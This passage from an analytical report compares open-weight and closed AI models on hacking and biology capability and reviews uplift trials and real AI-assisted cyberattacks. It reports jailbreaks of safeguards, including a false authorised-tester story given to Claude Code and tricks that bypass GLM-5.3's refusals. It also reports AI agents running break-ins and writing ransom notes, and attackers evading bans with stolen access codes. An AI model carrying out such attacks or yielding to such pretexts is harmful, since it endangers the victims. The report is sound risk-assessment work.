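OpenAI tested whether adaptation could bring the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, up to the level that its safety policy calls "High". In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In hacking, it means removing a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI concluded that the adapted model did not reach High in either field. It remained weaker than o3, which OpenAI also rated below High. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the adapted gpt-oss without any special training. OpenAI therefore judged that the release added little to what people could already download.

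The evaluation group METR (2025) reviewed the method as an outside party, at first from an early draft, but did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

OpenAI used its own training software and specialists, which a small group would not have had in 2025. If its team couldn't reach the High level, five people with a rented machine very probably couldn't either. The result becomes less reassuring over time, because the weights stay available while the methods for adapting them improve. A group can now train gpt-oss on the output of models that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

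The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness, which is that each new release can pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if the releases together add up to a large increase. By July 2026, Kimi K3 led the other open-weight models in the two governments' hacking tests, so a developer making the same comparison then would have measured its model against a much higher baseline.

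## How far freely downloadable models trail the best ones

A small group can get a capability as soon as somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it, often years before the group could afford to train one. The *lag* is the time between when the first closed model reaches a capability level and when the first open-weight model does. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put it between three and ten months. Distillation is one reason the lag is short.

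### Measuring the lag

The most direct method uses a single test. A researcher picks a score *s*, finds the dates on which a closed model and an open-weight model first reached it, and subtracts:

*L*(*s*) = *t*<sub>open</sub>(*s*) − *t*<sub>closed</sub>(*s*)

For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and set new highs on several tests. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 reached some of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those scores was 130 days, or 4.3 months. The method works only if someone tested the first model of each kind to reach the score. If nobody tested the first open-weight model to reach it, the measured lag is too long.

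Another way to compare models is to combine many tests into one index. On the May 2026 version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the original GPT-4 scored 126, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-5.5 scored 158. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a similar scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance.

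Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it was released on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 trailed it by five months. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, which included nearly every leading closed model of the previous eight months. Epoch AI therefore treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better, which gives a shorter lag than comparing the scores directly.

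All these figures measure how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models. People preparing for a new danger usually want to know how long it will take an open-weight model to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens.

Dating each lag by the closed model's release can create a false trend. An analyst working in June can only include closed models from March that open-weight models have already matched, so none of those lags is longer than three months. The average lag would appear to shrink towards the present even if nothing had changed. Dating each lag by the open-weight model's release avoids this.

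### Three months, four months or ten

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag rises to six months if an open-weight model must score higher than the closed model, not just match it. The choice of rule therefore matters more than the apparent change since October, which may partly reflect a change in how Epoch AI calculated the average.

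A separate threshold study in 2026 used 17 tests and about 110 pairs of closed and open-weight models. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests. The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. On both sets of tests, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

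Private tests can also mismeasure the lag. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics test, and closed models may have benefited from similar exposure elsewhere, which would make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, researchers also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing.

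The government agency CAISI avoided the hosting problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by downloading the model, running it on servers it rented and checking that it could reproduce the developer's published scores. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad), was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

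The results varied greatly from test to test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software repairs) | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
| PortBench (private software translation) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on the science questions but scored about half as much as the two best models on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and never published. Some of this contrast arises because every model scores near the maximum on the science questions. But Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

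### Government tests of hacking ability

Among dangerous capabilities, the lag has been measured most carefully for hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models. That comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

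AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technical person without security training could usually do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

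The second kind was a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore trailed the best models on the range by more than the headline figure of 4 to 7 months.

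The open-weight models cost much less to run at their developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per task | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, per task | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per 100-million-token run | $85 | $46 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, per 100-million-token run | $85 | $1.19 |

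The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they show the saving on work the open-weight model could already do reliably. At these prices, $1,000 would buy about 840 long runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro but only 11 with Opus 4.5. Extra runs help if a model fails by bad luck, but they help little if it gets stuck at the same step each time.

Kimi K3 appeared later in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint UK and US government assessment, tested it on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to build the most powerful attack it could. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

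On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The strongest closed models did so six or seven times out of ten.

An attacker may care more about the one success than about the average. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds that at least one works. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The zero out of 41 is firmer evidence, since a model that could fully exploit more than about 7% of such flaws would probably have succeeded at least once.

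### Four months from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The July tests did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A partial answer came on 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

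Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model. In *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training and reports that scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

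This affects the size of the minimum group because anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the base model. To match GLM-5.3's hacking ability, they needed further training but did not have to repeat the pre-training. Z.ai has not said what that training cost, and it has a large staff and many chips, so a small team probably could not have done the same in two months. Still, as with gpt-oss, tests at release can underestimate what others later make from the weights.

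How far GLM-5.3 closed the gap depends on the measure. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, which they describe as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. They found that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. By that measure, it trailed Mythos Preview by four to five months. The researchers all work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

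A broader measure gives a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October GLM-5.3 was at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Counting the same 6 to 7 months back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings can be right, because a model may be able to do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview but less often or on easier targets. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

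### Why the gap seems both to narrow and to widen

The lag shrinks in AISI's figures for hacking, grows slightly in Epoch AI's overall figures, and grows clearly in the threshold study. Newer results don't settle whether it is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a September 2026 test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind.

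| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Combined index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index, early 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Threshold study, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Threshold study, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
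| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. Researchers who start from January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 had just come out, will see the gap widen, while those who start from mid-2025 may see it narrow. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then drops suddenly. If no better open-weight model had followed Kimi K2.6, its five-month lag in April would have passed six months by the end of May.

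The measured gap also depends on the age of the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the models of its own time. A gap that looks large on a very new test can disappear once both kinds of model score near the maximum.

The lag in months can also change while the gap in points stays the same. The best closed score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. It then rose about twice as fast, reaching 174 by November with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An open-weight model eight points behind would trail by seven months at the first pace and by less than four at the second.

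That comparison is rough, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in. The score for OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 to 147 between the October 2025 and May 2026 versions. The results also omit models that companies keep private, which Epoch AI points out makes the true lag longer than the published one. Anthropic, for example, at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

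For these reasons, it is hard to argue that the lag is steadily growing or shrinking. The evidence that it is less than a year is much stronger, since even the private tests support that.

### The machine needed to run one

A downloaded model is useful only to someone with a computer that can run it. The main limit is memory, because all the model's parameters have to fit. Each parameter normally takes two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to four bits, called *quantisation*, cuts this to 15 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, has 32 gigabytes, enough for the quantised model but not the original.

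In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one such card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The table compares one example, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, with OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model released almost eight months before it. Artificial Analysis is an independent testing company, and LMArena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

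| Measure | o1, December 2024 | Qwen3-30B, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 75% | 71% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 84% | 81% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 52 | 53 |
| LMArena rating | 1,398 | 1,382 |

Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

The strongest open-weight models are far too large for a gaming graphics card. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. A machine with eight H100s, like the one used to rebuild GPT-2, has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of Kimi K2's size at four bits per parameter. It rents for about $24 an hour, so one person can use such a model without owning any special hardware.

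A cloud company can identify who is renting a machine and switch it off, so the 6-to-12-month lag for models that run on a gaming card is a better guide to when a capability moves beyond any provider's control.

Puri studied the same shift across more than 5,000 downloadable models and found that the model size needed for a competitive score on standard tests fell about tenfold in a year. A reduction that large could cut the memory a model needs from 150 gigabytes, which requires a server, to 15, which a gaming card can provide. Tuning models to the tests would exaggerate this fall too.

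Puri then simulated how much computing various harmful campaigns would need, including fraud and the spread of disinformation, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. Suppose a campaign sends 100,000 messages of 200 tokens each. A home computer that writes 50 tokens a second would finish all 20 million tokens in less than five days. The organisers would still need accounts to send the messages from, a list of victims and, for fraud, a way to collect the money.

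Puri also compared these campaigns with ordinary business workloads. Cloud companies can spot misuse from how much computing a customer uses only if a harmful campaign uses noticeably more than a legitimate business does. A campaign small enough to run on a home computer won't. A company's customer-service chatbot could easily write as many messages as the campaign in the example.

### What the tests leave out

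High scores don't guarantee that a model is useful. The lag in the threshold study was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, yet Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If so, open-weight models became much more useful while, by some measures, falling further behind.

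The cyber ranges are easier to attack than most real networks. They have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, their designers included a path to the goal, and the attacker starts with access to the network. Kimi K3's one success therefore suggests a danger mainly to small, badly protected organisations. However, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them, as a determined attacker would. In a controlled test on real software, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, got GLM-5.3 to break into recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing each.

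Comparisons of raw ability also leave out safeguards. For their capability tests, the two institutes switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal has to choose between a closed model that blocks many requests and a weaker open-weight model that blocks few. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. An open-weight model may therefore already be the most capable one available to a criminal, even if it trails the best closed models.

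Biology is the largest gap in the evidence. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models did. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its results. A lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking is therefore weak evidence of how soon an open-weight model could help someone make a pathogen.

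## What small groups have done with AI in trials and real incidents

A model can score well on biology questions and still be little help to an untrained person in a laboratory. Researchers test this by measuring *uplift*, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as a search engine. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into a working experiment.

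### 153 novices in a laboratory

The nonprofit organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in biology, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. A statistician randomly assigned them to two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 people could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

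Together, the five tasks imitated making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

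The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no significant difference. They may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. AI seems to have helped people start a task and get further into it more than it helped them finish.

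One reason, based on the chat records, is that the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly, though they explained routine procedures well. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined these records and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so developers can reduce such errors. Better models might not have helped the novices much if their only problem had been a lack of hands-on practice.

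### What the null result leaves open

Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work, but it does not rule out that they doubled the number who could.

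The interval is wide because so few people finished. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents forecast rates of 12% and 27%, also far too high. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

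A trial like this measures the average effect on its recruits, but the size of the smallest capable group depends on the most successful cases. The five people who finished without AI are therefore at least as relevant as the comparison. About one novice in 15, given an equipped laboratory and 156 hours, could complete the three central tasks with a search engine. This is still far from one person making a virus alone, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them.

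Novices may also be the wrong people to test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology could benefit more than novices can, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A group of five planning to work with pathogens would presumably try to include someone with that training.

### Trials without a laboratory

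AI helped novices much more when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult problems in virology and molecular biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people answered all the written questions, so the result depends on a few individuals.

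The models often did better alone than the novices did when using them, because the novices asked poor questions or failed to recognise a good answer. A trial that tests novices using a model can therefore understate what the model makes possible, unless the task has to be done by hand.

Amazon ran one of the largest trials of written attack planning, a type of test that falls somewhere between a quiz and laboratory work. The trial used a model Amazon had not yet released, and Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report the results in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The 527 participants had little or no relevant education. Each wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plot, playing a lone attacker with $7,500 or, in the nuclear case, a smuggler with $75,000. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who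 had used AI.

Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who planned from scratch with the model and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, and the biological plans improved the least of the four types. After Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters, the radiological result fell below the threshold. This strict rule avoids false alarms, but a smaller real improvement could easily fail it. The grades are also specialists' guesses about plans that nobody carried out.

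Developers have begun to change what they compare new models against. Reflection compared novices using its Beam model with novices using the open-weight Kimi K3, rather than with novices using a search engine. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Using Kimi K3 as the baseline makes sense for deciding whether another release adds danger, but it doesn't measure how much danger Kimi K3 had already added.

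### How a hacking trial went out of date

RAND ran a hacking trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three simulated attacks, each of which participants had to carry out from beginning to end. Half of the 157 participants could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed an attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with a technical background, mostly because AI helped novices get past the first questions. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, which slowed them down.

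In April 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run programs, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. When RAND published its null result on 28 May, this retest had already made it out of date.

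The retest had no control group, so it measured what an agent could do but not how much it improved a person's performance. The agent's own ability is arguably closer to what defenders need to know, because in 2025 a novice had to understand the chatbot's advice well enough to act on it, while in 2026 the agent acted on its own. Laboratory work is protected for longer because a person still has to handle the cells, although GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents already make specialised biological models easier for novices to use.

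The challenges were also easier than most real targets because nobody was defending them. AI doesn't always narrow the gap between amateurs and professionals. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them, though the teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

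### One person, many victims

Investigators have published several detailed accounts of real break-ins by very small groups. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains one of the earliest, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse contains more. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign that Amazon's investigators uncovered.

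| Case | People and skill | AI used | Time | Damage | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | One person, with some knowledge of hacking | Claude Code | About a month | At least 17 organisations potentially affected; ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 | Anthropic |
| Firewall break-ins, early 2026 | One person or a small group, low to medium skill | At least two commercial services | 39 days | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | AWS |
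| Political hacking, spring 2026 | One person who built custom tools with AI | Claude, through stolen access codes | About a month | At least 14 organisations entered out of 42 targets | Anthropic |
| Espionage from Hunan, 2026 | A team that included two undergraduates, one a former intern at a security company | Claude | Months | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records taken | Anthropic |

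The extortionist gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods and a false story about being an authorised tester. The agent looked for weak entry points, moved through the victims' networks and sorted what it had stolen. It also read victims' financial records to suggest how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The targets included hospitals, government bodies and emergency services. The file of methods suggests that the person already knew something about hacking, so the case is better evidence of one criminal doing a team's work than of a beginner becoming a criminal.

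Amazon's case is the most informative about failure, because the attacker left plans, tools and notes on a server that anyone could read. The attacker got into the firewalls by trying common passwords on devices with no second login check, not by exploiting a flaw in them. AI then produced so many custom tools that an investigator would normally have suspected a well-funded team. But the notes show that the attacker repeatedly failed against updated software and closed entry points. The attacker couldn't fix a failed attack or think of another, and moved on to easier victims. AI helped the attacker try more targets, but did much less to help the attacker break into harder ones.

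The political hacker got further. Working with Claude, this French speaker developed an attack on a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The hacker took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform used for political campaigns. The hacker also built a dark web search engine where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. Anthropic attributes the entire search engine to one person.

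The Hunan team used agents to look for flaws in security products around the clock. One of these searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. Two of the team's members were students, but calling them "undergraduates" understates their skill, because they were studying computing and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

Anthropic thinks these methods spread from state-sponsored groups to smaller ones. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company had detected in mid-September of that year. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting the same methods among every class of attacker it investigated. The order is less clear than this suggests, because in August 2025, a month before it detected the state-sponsored operation, Anthropic had published the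 case of the lone extortionist, who also used an agent for live break-ins.

### Twelve hours at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting body, targeted Anthropic itself. Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian news report based on the Washington Post's, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages among the data they reached.

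Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked the access the same day, and that customers' conversations, source code and model weights were safe. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its flaw-reporting programme's rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

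Both sides had a commercial reason to slant their accounts, but they agree that the agents got in. Cathedral's staff are professionals, so the case is evidence about a small expert firm rather than amateurs. The 12 hours also exclude the time Cathedral spent building the agents. The result still casts doubt on the plan to keep dangerous models secret, because a company that holds some of the world's most closely guarded weights could not keep a startup out of its salary records. Reaching the weights from there would be much harder, and Cathedral did not do it.

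### How far to trust the cases

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as its most notable, not as typical. Anthropic (2026) analysed a wider sample of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The people in the table are a tiny and unusually successful part of that population, so their results overstate what most such users achieve. The records also leave out anyone Anthropic didn't catch, including anyone running an open-weight model on a private machine, so they understate how much small groups have done with AI.

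Failures rarely become public, because an attacker has no reason to announce them and a victim may never notice. The Amazon case is a rare exception, and a propaganda operation documented by Anthropic is another. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The small firm matched the output of a large newsroom, but hardly any real readers responded, so output alone is a poor measure of harm.

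The companies that publish these reports also sell AI and security services, so they may publicize dramatic cases that advertise their vigilance and leave embarrassing ones unpublished. Amazon's account is easier to trust on this point than Anthropic's, because Amazon said the campaign had not involved its own cloud systems, and it did not name the AI services that were involved. But neither company has released enough data for outsiders to check how much of the work AI did.

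The hardest problem with the incidents is that, unlike the trials, they had no control groups, so nobody knows what these people would have done without AI. Anthropic says that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, and Amazon says something similar, but these are experienced investigators' judgements, not measurements. Anthropic itself notes that the attacks relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. An attacker could have tried common passwords on thousands of firewalls with an ordinary script. The political hacker's search engine and new WordPress attack are harder to explain without AI, because one person would have needed a lot of time and skill to produce both.

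I would put most weight on the two kinds of evidence together. The incidents can't establish cause, but RAND's retest showed that an agent could do the technical work of a simulated attack without a skilled operator, and in the incidents people used agents for similar work against real victims. The number of people needed for hacking has therefore probably fallen, at least against poorly defended targets. There is no equivalent evidence for biology. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found several people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation it described. Such attempts to get help are evidence of intent, but they don't show that the people involved could build a weapon.

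### Building a capability or renting one

None of the attackers in the table trained a model. They rented or stole access to AI and had it write their scanners, malicious programs and databases. The incidents are therefore evidence that the smallest group able to use a hacking capability has shrunk, but not that a small group could create a model with that capability. Creating one still took a company with a very large budget.

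As described at the start, a provider can cut off a group that rents its AI. Anthropic says it disrupted all of the operations it described, in several cases by banning accounts. But by then the extortionist had attacked 17 organisations, and the political hacker had worked for a month without an account of their own. The hacker collected access codes that other customers had carelessly exposed and switched between them, so the traffic blended with the owners' normal use and the owners paid the bill. Criminals now steal and resell such codes as a business. A group that buys stolen access needs almost no money, and a rule that providers must know their customers would identify the codes' owners instead of the group.

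Several groups also organised their agents with freely downloadable software such as PentAGI. With an open-weight model, the same setup would not need an AI provider. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that this is already practical for some tasks, although the best closed models are still more reliable.

A case from before the chatbots comes closer to building a dangerous capability. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, from a small American drug-discovery company, described reversing the aim of a model they used to search for medicines. The software normally avoided toxic molecules. When set to look for them, it proposed thousands within hours, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers did this as a thought experiment for a security conference and made none of the molecules. They adapted their own specialised tool instead of renting a frontier model, and they needed little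 computing power, so a limit on very large training runs would not have affected them. The experiment produced only a list of predictions, and making any of the substances would have required chemists, ingredients and a laboratory.

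## Biotechnology: how the smallest capable team shrank

The drug-discovery researchers of 2022 had a list of dangerous molecules but could not make them without chemists and a laboratory. For viruses, biologists have spent more than two decades making the step from information to physical object cheaper. A virus's genome is a string of chemical units called bases, or nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. Anyone can copy the written sequence, and companies sell DNA made to order.

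### Viruses built from published sequences

In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The work took about three years and was funded by a US military research grant of about $300,000. A year later Craig Venter and three colleagues built a slightly smaller virus, phiX174, in two weeks. PhiX174 infects only bacteria and is simpler to work with, so the comparison exaggerates how much easier it had become to synthesize a virus.

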